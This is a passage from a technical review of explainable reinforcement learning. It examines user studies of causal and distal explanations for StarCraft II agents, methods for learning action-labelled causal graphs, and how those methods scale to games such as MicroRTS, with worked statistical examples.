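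Participants given distal explanations did better than those given no explanation in every scenario, but they did significantly better than those given causal explanations only in the collaborative one. Participants given causal explanations did better than those given none only in the adversarial match, by 15 percentage points. The gap was the same in the earlier experiment, where the causal group earned 68% of the available points and the group without explanations earned 53%. The repeated gap is some evidence that the earlier result was real, although both results come from the same team and the same kind of match. No other team appears to have replicated either study.

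### Four answers from each person

The z-tests treat the 120 answers behind each proportion as independent, but they come from 30 people who answered four questions each. Someone who has understood a scenario will tend to get several questions right. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the test statistic is too large by a factor of about

1 + (4 − 1)ρ

In the adversarial match, the test statistic for causal explanations compared with no explanations is 5.44, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.14 between the same participant's answers is enough to bring it below that threshold. In the collaborative task, the statistic for distal compared with causal explanations is 25.5. Even if every participant had got all four answers right or all four wrong (ρ = 1), the statistic would be divided by 4, giving 6.4, which is still significant.

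The researchers also ran t-tests, which give similar results. In the adversarial task, the advantage of causal explanations over no explanations just misses significance (p = 0.056). In the collaborative task, the advantage of distal over causal explanations is still significant (p < 0.001). These p-values are consistent with a paired t-test, which is wrong for groups made up of different people, but that mistake could hardly produce a difference as large as the one in the collaborative task.

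The researchers made nine such comparisons and mention no correction for multiple testing. Dividing the 5% significance level by nine gives a threshold of 0.0056. The collaborative result is still clearly significant at this threshold, but the advantage of distal explanations over no explanations in the rescue scenario is no longer significant (p = 0.010 in the t-test).

### Naming the step that people must choose

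The collaborative gain of 31 percentage points is therefore unlikely to be chance. The researchers write that further work is needed to find out why distal explanations did so well there. They list as a limitation of the study that people may have had commonsense knowledge about the other two scenarios. This could explain the smaller gain in the rescue scenario, where people without explanations were already right 62% of the time. It fits the adversarial match less well, because people without explanations did worst there and so had the most room to improve.

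Another possibility, which nobody seems to have tested, is that the distal explanation reveals much of the answer. The collaborative task consists of building things in the right order, and a distal explanation names a later action in that order. That action is by definition the agent's own, but the participant's job is to support the agent, so knowing what the agent is preparing to build makes the right choice easy to infer. A causal explanation gives an immediate reason and the goal but doesn't name the later action, and participants who received one in this task scored only four points higher than those who received no explanation.

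The adversarial result, where distal explanations led causal ones by only seven points, fits this idea too. An explanation that a marine will "enable the attack" doesn't reveal the agent's next action, because the agent may train several more marines first.

The test clips showed new situations, so participants had to remember the sequence of steps and apply it rather than copy an answer they had just read. Knowing the sequence is useful to someone working alongside an agent, so the result is good evidence that distal explanations can help people cooperate with it. It is weaker evidence that people understood why the agent acted, since a plain list of the steps might have worked just as well.

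A control group could settle this if its members read only "after this, the agent will build X", with no reason or goal. If they did as well as the distal group, the rest of the explanation would have added nothing to their scores. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) suggest a similar baseline that only describes the agent's next action.

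The same difficulty arises in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), where users received an explanation of which tasks could come next and then answered prediction questions. The study's test for "why not?" questions was better because users had to understand the explanation well enough to apply it elsewhere. They saw a failed task on one map, with the conditions it had violated, and then made a prediction on a second map.

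Even without a leak, the comparison doesn't isolate the later action, because only the distal explanations could include thresholds such as 18 army units.

### Next-action prediction as a measure of understanding

Gyevnar and Towers cite the 120-person study as an example of next-action prediction. They like that the right answer is easy to check and that the test works in almost any environment. But they note that people may guess the answer, and that an agent that takes thousands of actions can have a strategy that no single action reveals. They also point out that a fair test must keep the agent's next action out of the explanation, even though some explanations need to include it. This problem is especially serious for distal explanations, because their purpose is to name a coming action.

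One alternative is to ask people what the agent is trying to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

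| What the explanation showed | Correct goal (%) | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7 | 3.50 |
| The parts of the image that most influenced the next action | 22.5 | 3.23 |

People did best with the two kinds of explanation that describe the agent's future, which gives some support to the idea behind distal explanations. However, the video differed from the other explanations in format as well as content. The reward forecasts' lead came almost entirely from one goal, losing a life, which people could recognise because only it had negative rewards.

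This test wouldn't work for action influence models, because their explanations state the goal in every answer. Gyevnar and Towers also propose a test that would suit these models better, in which people say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Someone who had understood the explanation about 18 army units could say that an agent with 12 marines will probably not attack yet, and roughly how many more it needs. As long as the situation was new, the explanation wouldn't contain the answer.

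Researchers still use action prediction to test understanding. In *CausalXRL*, experts with access to local causal models predicted an agent's strategic plan. In *ReShap*, participants worked out the agent's action from an interpretable policy in front of them. The *ReShap* task tests whether people can read the policy, whereas Madumal and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to new clips.

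Success at one such task doesn't guarantee success at another. In *ACTER* (2024), people saw simulated car crashes with counterfactual explanations, which described how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants with explanations identified the cause of an agent's problem 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. Neither study used an action influence model, and participants in both StarCraft II experiments only had to say what should happen next, so none of these studies shows how well such a model would help people find an agent's faults.

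### Whether people liked the explanations

In both StarCraft II experiments, participants also rated the explanations on a five-point satisfaction scale that Robert Hoffman and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). In the 120-person study, causal explanations led on every item, but not always significantly:

| Item | Lead over none | p | Lead over relevant-variable | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
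| Complete | 0.71 | 0.061 | 0.87 | 0.012 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.75 | 0.039 | 1.01 | 0.002 |
| Satisfying | 0.63 | 0.082 | 0.74 | 0.029 |
| Helps me understand | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.40 | 0.316 |

The comparison with no explanation is odd, because that group had only the clips and perhaps the description of the scene to rate. The result in the last row is more interesting, because people with causal explanations predicted significantly better than either baseline group but did not report significantly better understanding.

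In the 90-person study, the researchers counted how often people gave the top rating of 5. These are the percentages for distal and causal explanations:

| Item | Adversarial (distal / causal) | Rescue (distal / causal) | Collaborative (distal / causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56 / 45 | 33 / 35 | 40 / 20 |
| Sufficient detail | 56 / 40 | 35 / 34 | 41 / 18 |
| Satisfying | 46 / 40 | 29 / 36 | 42 / 23 |
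| Understanding | 46 / 39 | 35 / 37 | 42 / 19 |

All four differences in the collaborative scenario are significant. In the other scenarios, the only significant difference is for sufficient detail in the adversarial match (p = 0.014). That result is weak because it is one of twelve comparisons and the test again pools four ratings per person. People who like one explanation usually like the next, and a correlation of 0.19 between one person's ratings would make the result non-significant. Counting only ratings of 5 also hides any shift between lower ratings, such as from 3 to 4.

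At the end of the experiment, participants used a slider to compare causal and distal explanations side by side. The paper doesn't report the result, which would have been the most direct evidence of which kind people prefer.

The researchers remark that the ratings mirror the prediction scores. Both measures do show the clearest advantage for distal explanations in the same scenario, but they match less closely when the scenarios are compared with each other. People given distal explanations predicted correctly 80% of the time in the rescue scenario and 60% in the adversarial match, yet they gave fewer top ratings in the rescue scenario on every item.

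Other studies have also found that ratings are a poor guide to performance. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated a description of the agent's next action almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and most of the overall ratings, and participants were often overconfident. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), satisfaction depended mostly on whether people found an explanation trustworthy and its suggested change feasible.

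The ratings show that people liked the collaborative distal explanations, which matters if anyone is to use them, but the ratings add little evidence that people understood the agent. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human evaluation can reward persuasive explanations over accurate ones, and it prefers measures that don't involve people, such as fidelity. This concern applies less to the prediction tests about the agent, because a persuasive but false account of its strategy should lead people to wrong answers.

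### Trust in the agent

The 120-person study also tested whether understanding an agent better makes people trust it more. At the end, participants rated the agent on another of Hoffman's scales, with items on whether they felt confident in it and found it predictable, reliable and safe. The causal groups had somewhat higher averages, but no difference was significant. With 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 90-person study did not measure trust.

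Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust the agent, or that it is "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, their hypothesis was mistaken, because people who understand a poor player should trust it less. Trust calibration matters more, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes as knowing when to trust a model and when not to. An average trust rating for a single agent cannot measure this. Researchers would need agents of different skill to see whether explanations lead people to trust the better player more and the worse one less.

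## Drawing the causal graph by hand or learning it from interaction data

Every explanation from an action influence model depends on a causal graph. In the original work, people drew the graph and the program learned only the equations. Madumal and colleagues drew one for each of the six domains in which they tested task prediction, and more for the rescue and collaborative scenarios. Yu and colleagues later developed a program that learns the graph from the agent's recorded experience. In a small StarCraft II game, the learned graph shows that barracks depend on supply depots, which the hand-drawn graph leaves out, but it omits the fact that workers bring in money.

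### What the designers had to supply

The argument for drawing graphs by hand is that people can easily specify the directions of influence and can check them against data. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* concedes that this may become infeasible in larger domains. It treats obtaining a graph as a separate problem from using one to generate explanations, and leaves the problem of obtaining one to future work.

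The direction of an arrow is often easy to decide, since barracks produce marines and not the reverse. But a designer also has to decide which arrows exist. The StarCraft II graph has nine variables, which form 72 ordered pairs. With four actions, that makes 288 possible labelled arrows, and the graph includes twelve. Its most obvious fault is that it has no arrow from supply depots (S) to barracks (B).

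In some domains, choosing the direction of an arrow is also a problem. In MountainCar, the car's velocity changes its position, but its position also changes its velocity, because position determines the slope and therefore the pull of gravity along the track. An acyclic graph with one node per variable can include only one of these arrows.

Checking a hand-drawn graph against data catches only some of the designer's mistakes. If the designer draws an unnecessary arrow, the regression can give that input a weight near zero. But each equation includes only the inputs that the graph specifies, so fitting the equations cannot reveal a missing arrow. To find one, a program has to test pairs of variables that the designer left unconnected.

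### Testing every pair of variables

Yu and colleagues divide each step of the agent's experience into inputs and outputs. The inputs, u, are the current state variables and the action variables. The outputs, v, are the state variables' next values and any "outcomes", such as whether a spacecraft has crashed. Every arrow runs from an input to an output because the inputs come first in time.

The user defines the reward variables as functions of the step, so they no longer depend on which variables happen to lack outgoing arrows.

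The program draws arrows by this rule:

uᵢ ∈ PA(vⱼ) ⇔ not (uᵢ ⊥ vⱼ | u₋ᵢ)

PA(vⱼ) is the set of parents of vⱼ, ⊥ means "is independent of", and u₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except uᵢ. There is an arrow from uᵢ to vⱼ if uᵢ helps to predict vⱼ even when we know every other input.

Here are four invented steps in which the agent builds one supply depot:

| Game time now | Depots now | Depots next |
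|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4 |
| 140 | 3 | 4 |
| 140 | 4 | 5 |
| 180 | 4 | 5 |

Over the whole table, later times go with more depots, but time adds nothing once we know the current number of depots. In the first two rows the time differs, yet the agent has three depots now and four next in both. In the last two rows the time also differs, and the agent has four now and five next in both. The program therefore draws no arrow from time. It does draw one from "depots now", because in the middle two rows the next number of depots differs even though the time is the same.

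The same rule would probably remove the arrow from workers to depots, which is the only one labelled "build supply depot" in the hand-drawn graph. If we know how many depots and how much money the agent has, the number of workers should hardly help us predict how many depots it will have next.

Controlling for every other input also deals with confounding when the agent's choices depend on the state. Suppose the agent trains marines whenever it has plenty of barracks, and training marines uses up money. The number of barracks is then correlated with the amount of money at the next step, even if barracks have no direct effect on money. Holding the action fixed removes this correlation.

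Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds the correct parents under two assumptions. The outputs must be independent of each other given the inputs, and the data must be "faithful", which means that two variables are independent only when the graph implies it. They also prove that the result is the same whatever policy collected the data, as long as the policies produce the same range of situations and actions. If an agent builds a depot exactly when it has fewer than three, the action never varies for a given state, so the test would find that the action affects nothing.

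With real data, the program checks for dependence with an existing test called Fast CIT, and it also needs a cutoff, η, to decide when a dependence is strong enough. In the appendix proof, a smaller η gives fewer arrows, as with a significance level, but the main text says at one point that it gives a denser graph.

The testing takes a lot of computation. With n variables there are about n² pairs to test, and each test takes longer when more variables have to be held fixed. Yu and colleagues give the total time as on the order of n³N log N for N recorded steps, so doubling the number of variables makes the testing take about eight times as long.

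### Turning one graph into arrows for each action

The tests produce a single graph in which the action is a node. An action influence model must also specify which of a variable's parents matter under each action. Yu and colleagues obtain this from the neural networks that predict the outputs.

For each output vⱼ, the network converts the action into a list of numbers qʲ, called a query. Each state variable sᵢ has a learned list of its own, kᵢ, called a key. The influence weight of sᵢ on vⱼ is

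αᵢʲ = exp(kᵢ · qʲ) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ · qʲ))

where the dot multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and the sum runs over all the state variables that are parents of vⱼ. The action's own weight is 1 divided by the same denominator, so all the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each parent's contribution by its weight, adds the results and turns the total into a prediction. This is a form of attention, a common technique by which neural networks decide how much to use each part of their input.

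Suppose the next number of barracks has three state variables as parents: the current number of barracks, the number of depots and the amount of money. The products kᵢ · qʲ below are invented, and the weights follow from the formula.

| Parent | Product, "build barracks" | Weight | Product, "train marine" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks now | 1.5 | 0.46 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Depots | 1 | 0.28 | −2 | 0.01 |
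| Money | 0.5 | 0.17 | −2 | 0.01 |
| The action itself | | 0.10 | | 0.05 |

For "build barracks", the denominator is 1 + 4.48 + 2.72 + 1.65 = 9.85, and the weight of depots is 2.72 / 9.85 = 0.28. The program keeps only the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ. With τ = 0.1, it keeps all three parents under "build barracks" but only the current number of barracks under "train marine", which is correct because training a marine doesn't change the number of barracks.

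In the published version of the paper, Yu and colleagues add that a larger τ is acceptable for explanations, because an explanation can leave out weak influences. They don't report the value of τ they used.

This design also removes the original method's restriction to a short list of actions, because the action is a number in the query. The program can calculate weights for a throttle of 0.3 even if the agent never used exactly that value.

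The network multiplies each weight by the parent's contribution, so the weight alone doesn't measure the size of an effect. A parent with a weight of 0.05 can matter more than one with a weight of 0.3 if its contribution is ten times as large. A given parent's contribution doesn't depend on the action, so we can compare its weights across actions. Using a single threshold to compare different parents is less reliable.

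The weights also don't depend on the state, which affects the explanations. Depots get the same weight under "build barracks" whether the agent has none or seven, although the game requires only one.

### Following an action to its rewards

To explain an action, the program carries out these steps:

1. It starts from the current state and the action, and uses the learned model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely next H steps. If it has a recording of what happened next, it can use that instead.
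2. It makes a copy of the variables for each step and connects them with the arrows that belong to the action at that step.
3. For the first step, it leaves out any arrow into a variable that the action doesn't influence.
4. It searches for all paths from the current state to the rewards the user is interested in. Together these paths form the causal chain.

Yu and colleagues show a four-step chain from Build-Marine, a small game adapted from StarCraft II. The agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible and earns a reward of 1 for each. The six state variables are workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and game time. At each step the agent chooses which kind of unit to build, or none, and simple hand-written rules handle the details.

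| Step | Action | Main change | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | build supply depots | depots 7 → 11 | 505 → 330 |
| 2 | build barracks | barracks 1 → 3 | 330 → 465 |
| 3 | build barracks | barracks 3 → 6 | 465 → 430 |
| 4 | train marines | marines 0 → 6 | |

In the shortened explanation, the agent builds depots because this will eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6, which brings a reward of 6. The chain improves on the hand-drawn graph by including the link from depots to barracks. It also includes the later actions in order, which the distal explanations needed a separate network to predict.

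Yu and colleagues interpret the chain as showing that the agent builds depots to gain permission to build barracks and to provide enough supply for marines. The first reason cannot be right in this example, because the agent already had seven depots and a barracks. Since the weights ignore the state, the arrow from depots to barracks appears whether or not another depot is needed. The second may be right, but checking it would require simulating the same steps without the new depots.

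The appendix describes something close to this for "why not?" questions. The program replaces the agent's action with the one the user asked about, simulates again and compares the two shortened chains. It keeps the variables that appear in only one chain or have different values in the two. This corrects the faulty intersection in the original definition, and the program can simulate both actions in the same way. The chain also starts from the variables at the tails of the arrows, such as money, so it can include preconditions. But the paper gives no worked example of a contrastive explanation.

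### Recovering a known set of arrows

In a real game nobody has a complete list of the correct arrows. Yu and colleagues therefore built an artificial environment with five state variables and an action a that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. N(m, s) is random noise with mean m and spread s:

- x₁′ = x₁ + N(1, 1)
- x₂′ = x₁ if a = 0, otherwise x₂, plus N(0, 1)
- x₃′ = x₃ plus x₁, x₂, 5 or 10 for actions 0 to 3, plus N(0, 1)
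- x₄′ = 0.1x₃ + 0.9x₄ + N(0, 0.5)
- t′ = t plus 10, 20, 5 or 5 for actions 0 to 3

The difficulty is that x₁ and t both keep growing. They are strongly correlated, but neither influences the other.

The researchers compared their method with two alternatives. One divides the data by action and runs the independence tests separately on each part. The other skips the tests, treats every input as a possible parent and relies on the attention weights alone.

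| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Shared graph from tests, then attention | 99.3 |
| Separate graph for each action | 97.0 |
| Attention alone | 90.0 |

The paper doesn't define accuracy, but it is presumably the share of correct decisions about whether an arrow exists. Each of the four actions has 25 pairs of a current and a next state variable, which makes 100 decisions, and 26 of these arrows exist according to the equations. If so, a program that drew no arrows would score 74%, while attention alone makes about ten mistakes, the separate graphs three, and the combined method fewer than one on average.

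The gap between attention alone and the other two methods is large enough to matter. The gap between 99.3% and 97.0% is only about two arrows in one environment that the researchers designed themselves, and they report no measure of spread. The small gap also weakens their claim that learning a separate graph for each action is intractable, since the simpler method did nearly as well with four actions.

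Without the tests, every input could be a parent, and in Build-Marine the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots after the agent built some. The resulting explanation was that the agent would have four depots because the game time was 140. Time predicts the number of depots well because the agent always builds more as the game goes on, but it does not cause them. In the graph from the tests, time influences only itself.

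### The lunar lander and the cost of a sparse graph

Yu and colleagues used a version of LunarLander to show that the method can handle continuous actions. The state has seven variables: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity and whether the legs are touching the ground. The agent sets one throttle for the main engine and another for the lateral engines, each to any value between −1 and 1.

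They added noise to the actions of an agent they had already trained and recorded 150,000 steps. To keep the chain readable, they included only the rewards for getting closer to the target and for reducing the angle. In the resulting chain, the engines change the three velocities, which then change the angle and the distance to the target. The physics is correct, and an engineer would have drawn the same arrows. It is encouraging that the program found them, though the chain is less informative than it would be in a domain that nobody understands.

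The researchers also tested whether the model is accurate enough to train an agent. The agent collected real experience, the program learned the graph and equations from it, and the agent then improved its policy by training in simulations from the model. They compared their sparse model with two dense models that use every input to predict every output, and with learning without a model. In all four environments, the sparse model achieved returns very close to those of the dense models. Agents with a model learned faster than those without one in CartPole and the lander with discrete actions, and reached higher returns in Build-Marine. In the continuous lander, final returns were similar, but learning was more stable with a model.

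They conclude that the explainable model loses little performance, but this depends on how sparse the graphs were. For the learning curves, the cutoff η was 0.1 in CartPole, 0.15 in Build-Marine, 0.3 in the discrete lander and 0.4 in the continuous one. If η is a significance level, a cutoff of 0.4 keeps about 40% of the arrows that shouldn't exist. The continuous lander has nine inputs and ten outputs, which gives 90 pairs to test. If 60 of them have no real connection, about 24 false arrows will appear. With that many extra arrows, it is not surprising that the model predicts about as well as a dense one.

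The lander's explanations came from a different graph, with η = 0.05, so Yu and colleagues used the same model for training and explanation only in Build-Marine. They argue that one model can do both, which should make the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. But even in Build-Marine, the policy is a separate network that doesn't use the model when it chooses an action. The causal chain shows what the action is likely to lead to, given what the agent would do next, but the policy may have chosen the action for some other reason.

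None of these experiments had human participants, so we don't know whether users understand chains from a learned graph as well as they understood those from the hand-drawn one, or whether they would notice a false arrow.

### What a missing arrow means

The learned graphs lack some arrows that one would expect. In Build-Marine, no arrow runs from workers to money, although workers gather the minerals used to buy everything else. In the lunar lander, no variable influences the outcome "rest", which records whether the lander has come to rest.

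Yu and colleagues explain the missing arrow from workers by a lack of exploration. The agent seldom built more workers, so the data contained too little evidence of their effect. This is plausible. If the agent has 12 workers throughout and its money rises by 60 per step, the equations

- money′ = money + 60
- money′ = money + 5 × workers

fit equally well. The test needs steps with different numbers of workers, and there are hardly any.

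Because of this gap, if the agent did build a worker and a user asked why, the program would find no path from the worker through money to new marines. If the user asked "why not build workers?", the simulation would show no extra income, and the program would answer that workers bring no benefit.

The mistake may sustain itself, because in Build-Marine the agent learns from the model's simulations. A model without the arrow predicts no benefit from extra workers, so the agent has no reason to build them, and the next batch of real data again contains few steps with them. The program relearns the graph every few rounds, but this helps only if the agent happens to try something different. Yu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but one could test it by forcing the agent to build extra workers in some matches and checking whether the arrow appears.

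They first explain the lander's missing arrows as they did for the workers, writing that the policy gave too few opportunities to find out what influences "rest". But they then conclude that "rest" is "not an important consideration in the agent's policy", because it appears in no causal chain.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the agent can be aiming to come to rest even if this is rare in the data. In the standard benchmark, an episode ends when the lander comes to rest, so it can happen at most once per flight. If a flight takes 300 steps, 150,000 steps contain at most 500 cases, and a test can easily miss what distinguishes them. The agent also earns reward for coming to rest.

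To find out which interpretation is right, one could count how often the lander came to rest in the recorded data, and then collect more steps close to the ground. If the arrows appear, the problem was the data. One could also train a second agent without the reward for resting to see whether that reward affects the agent's behavior. The graph can't show this, because its arrows describe how the environment works and not what the policy responds to.

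An arrow can also be missing from a learned graph because its effect is weak. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) compares a learned graph with the true one in a simulated physical system. The program found most of the true arrows but missed seven, all concerning how an electrostatic-like force changes with distance. The researchers suggest that the program couldn't detect these because the other forces were more significant.

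Finally, the independence test can miss two causes whose values always match. In the invented frames used earlier to fit the equations, depots and barracks always have the same value. Once we know one, the other adds nothing to a prediction of army size, so the test would reject both arrows.

### Making the agent test its own graph

The distal-explanation paper suggests influencing the agent's exploration during training to learn graphs better suited to explanation. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) had already described a method for this, which rewards an agent for actions that could prove its causal graph wrong.

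They illustrate the problem with a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Someone who has always lived near roosters may predict the sunrise from the crowing. Moving somewhere without roosters will correct the mistake, but spending more mornings in the same place won't.

Their program first fits a linear equation for each variable, using the values of all variables at the previous step. A penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, and the program draws an arrow wherever a weight remains large. To test an arrow with a positive weight, it rewards the agent for making the variable at the start of the arrow as large as possible while keeping the variable at the end as small as possible. For the false arrow from game time to depots, it would reward the agent for reaching a late stage of the game with no depots. The program then adds the new data, learns the graph again and designs another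 test.

The graph they are looking for is the one that does best under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

L_π(G) is the prediction error of graph G on data from policy π. A graph that relies on the rooster has a small error for people who stay at home but a large one for people who travel, so this definition excludes it. In a grid world with keys, chests and food, the approach produced better graphs than those learned from random actions or from the actions of an agent trained on the game's own reward.

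This reward tests arrows already in the graph. To find a missing one, such as the arrow from workers to money, the agent would need a reward for creating unusual situations, for example having very few or very many workers. A separate agent could collect this data, so the agent we want to explain doesn't have to change.

Volodin and colleagues also show that the best graph can depend on the policy, however much data there is. In their example, the agent's previous action determines which of two states it is in, but the agent cannot see which. The proof that the parents are the same for any policy assumes that the inputs include everything relevant, so it doesn't cover this example. That assumption is also doubtful in StarCraft II, where a player doesn't see the whole state.

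A sensible compromise would be to have designers check learned graphs and to test hand-drawn graphs against data. A designer who saw the learned Build-Marine graph would immediately ask why it doesn't show workers bringing in money, and a program that tested the hand-drawn graph might well find that barracks depend on depots. The designer would only have to judge the disagreements, which would take far less work than drawing every arrow.

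### Models that explain only the environment

Learning a graph is not enough to explain an agent. Volodin and colleagues aim to find the correct causal model of the environment, and they use the agent only to collect data. Volodin's 2021 thesis, *CauseOccam*, learns a small set of hidden variables from complex observations, together with a sparse graph over them. Yu and colleagues write that the method improves understanding of the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour.

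That thesis addresses a limitation of Yu and colleagues' own method, which still requires somebody to choose the variables. The Build-Marine interface provides hundreds, and they cut these to six by hand before testing any arrows. The choice of variables limits the possible explanations just as the choice of arrows does. If the six had not included money, no test could have revealed that building requires it.

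The same three researchers later reduced the number of arrows that need testing. In *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024) group objects into classes and assume that objects of the same class follow the same rules. Their StarCraft example has two marines and three zerglings (small enemy creatures), each with a health, a position and an action. Testing every arrow separately would mean testing 15 inputs against 10 outputs, or 150 pairs. With classes, the program checks only general relationships, such as whether a zergling's position affects a marine's health. By their definitions there are 36 of these, 12 within one object and 24 between objects, and the number stays at 36 when more marines or zerglings are added.

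The program compares how well it predicts an output with and without a given input, and draws an arrow between them if the difference exceeds a threshold. The paper also criticises learning graphs through sparsity, the method Volodin used, because there is no theoretical guarantee that the simplest graph that predicts well is the causal one.

This later model also describes only the environment. To explain an agent with it, one would have to add a way to find which arrows matter under each action and a simulation of what the agent's policy does next, both of which the 2023 method has.

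## Games with many units, larger state spaces and other domains

Researchers have tested action-labelled causal graphs mainly on small problems. These are the sizes that Madumal and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report:

| Researchers | Domain | State variables | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | MountainCar | 3 | 3 |
| | CartPole | 4 | 2 |
| | Taxi | 4 | 6 |
| | LunarLander | 8 | 4 |
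| | StarCraft II match | 9 | 4 |
| | BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 |
| Yu and colleagues | CartPole | 4 | 2 |
| | Artificial environment | 5 | 4 |
| | Build-Marine | 6 | 5 |
| | LunarLander | 7 | 4, or two continuous throttles |

The largest graph, for BipedalWalker, has 14 variables, which are probably only part of what the agent observes. The standard version of the environment gives the agent 24 numbers, ten of which are lidar distances, so the graph seems to leave out the lidar readings.

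Madumal and colleagues call the StarCraft II match a "toned-down version" of the game. The agent in their worked example had 22 army units but only four actions, so it could not give each unit a separate order. In a full game, an agent observes far more and commands many units at once.

### From thousands of features to a few counts

Observations can become large even in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game that researchers use in place of StarCraft II. The map has 16 × 16 cells, and 27 features describe each cell: eight for the type of unit, three for its owner, five for the resources it carries, five for its health and six for its current action. Each observation therefore has 6,912 features.

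A causal graph over these 6,912 features would have almost 48 million ordered pairs of variables. The running time of Yu and colleagues' tests grows with the cube of the number of variables, so going from 14 variables to 6,912 would multiply it by about 120 million.

The graph would also be useless to a spectator. A unit that moves one cell to the right disappears from one set of features and appears in another, so most arrows would describe movement between neighbouring cells. Pixels have the same problem, since no single pixel represents a marine or a barracks. Someone therefore has to choose which quantities to use as variables.

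*CausalXRL*, which Yanming Zhang, Eric Papenhausen and Klaus Mueller of Stony Brook University presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, relies on experts on the game to choose the concepts. For MicroRTS, the experts chose counts of each type of unit on each side, such as the number of blue (allied) workers or red (enemy) barracks. Some programs find concepts automatically, but the researchers point out that people still have to group, prune and align the results.

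Their appendix describes a procedure for choosing the variables:

1. Each expert watches a sample of clips, including failures and rare events, and proposes variables independently.
2. The experts discuss conflicting proposals while looking at the same clip, so one person can change the list by showing a case where a variable fails.
3. They vote on each proposal, and the votes can be weighted by confidence.
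4. Programmers write code to extract the accepted variables, and check its output against experts' labels on new clips.

The weighted score is the sum of each expert's confidence times their vote, divided by the sum of the confidences. If two experts accept "number of barracks" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third rejects it with a confidence of 0.5, the score is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. The researchers accept a variable if its score exceeds a threshold set in advance.

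This is more careful than having one researcher pick the variables, but the paper doesn't report how many experts took part for MicroRTS or what they rejected. The resulting counts also omit the units' locations, so ten attackers beside the enemy's base look the same as ten at home. The original StarCraft II graph at least had variables for the locations of the army and the enemy.

### Why one action no longer fits one arrow

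One of the two objections that Zhang and colleagues make to action influence models in games like this is that the effect of an arrow may combine many simultaneous orders from both players, so labeling the arrow with a single action makes no sense.

A player with eight workers chooses one of six action types for each worker at every step: do nothing, move, harvest, return resources, produce or attack. Even ignoring directions and targets, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations. If each combination counts as one action, the designer would need equations for all of them, and the agent would rarely repeat any.

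The original definition can partly accommodate many units, because it gives a variable one equation for each *set* of actions that influences it. Five kinds of order, not counting "nothing", form 31 non-empty sets, which is manageable. But a set doesn't include how many units received each order, and three workers harvesting bring in more than one does. Yu and colleagues' network takes the action as numbers, so one could give it the number of units under each order. The objection is therefore strong against the original method but less clearly so against the later one. It also depends on how the agent acts, because an agent that chooses only between broad options such as "attack" and "train a marine" takes one action per step, however many units there are.

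The other objection is that a unit's abilities largely determine which arrows appear. When attacking units are destroying the enemy's base, for example, there will always be an arrow from them to the base, because attacking is all they can do. Zhang and colleagues argue that a viewer learns little from this arrow that they couldn't learn by watching the game.

This seems right for experts, but a newcomer may not know what each building is for. The objection also applies to their own graphs. In one example, they interpret an arrow from blue barracks to blue "Light" units as meaning that more barracks can produce more of these units, which follows just as directly from the rules of the game.

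### Estimating the effect of one count on another

Their alternative removes the action labels and estimates how each count affects the change in every other count:

1. The program replays matches and records the counts whenever at least one of them changes.
2. It calculates how much each count changes from one record to the next.
3. For each ordered pair of variables, it fits a model that predicts the change in the second from the level of the first, together with the other variables.
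4. It uses the model to compare a higher level of the first variable with a lower one, keeping the other inputs the same.
5. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects are all above zero or all below it.

The models are Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which make each prediction by summing the outputs of many small regression trees. Fitting produces many plausible versions of this sum, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the estimate is.

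Before fitting, the program puts the counts on a common scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. By default, it compares these two levels.

Suppose that blue has one barracks on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The program then compares 1.5 barracks with 1, which is no stranger than the 1.99 barracks in the distal-explanation paper. Here are four invented versions of the model for the arrow from barracks to "Ranged" units, which can shoot from a distance:

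| Version of the model | Change in Ranged with 1.5 barracks | Change with 1 barracks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
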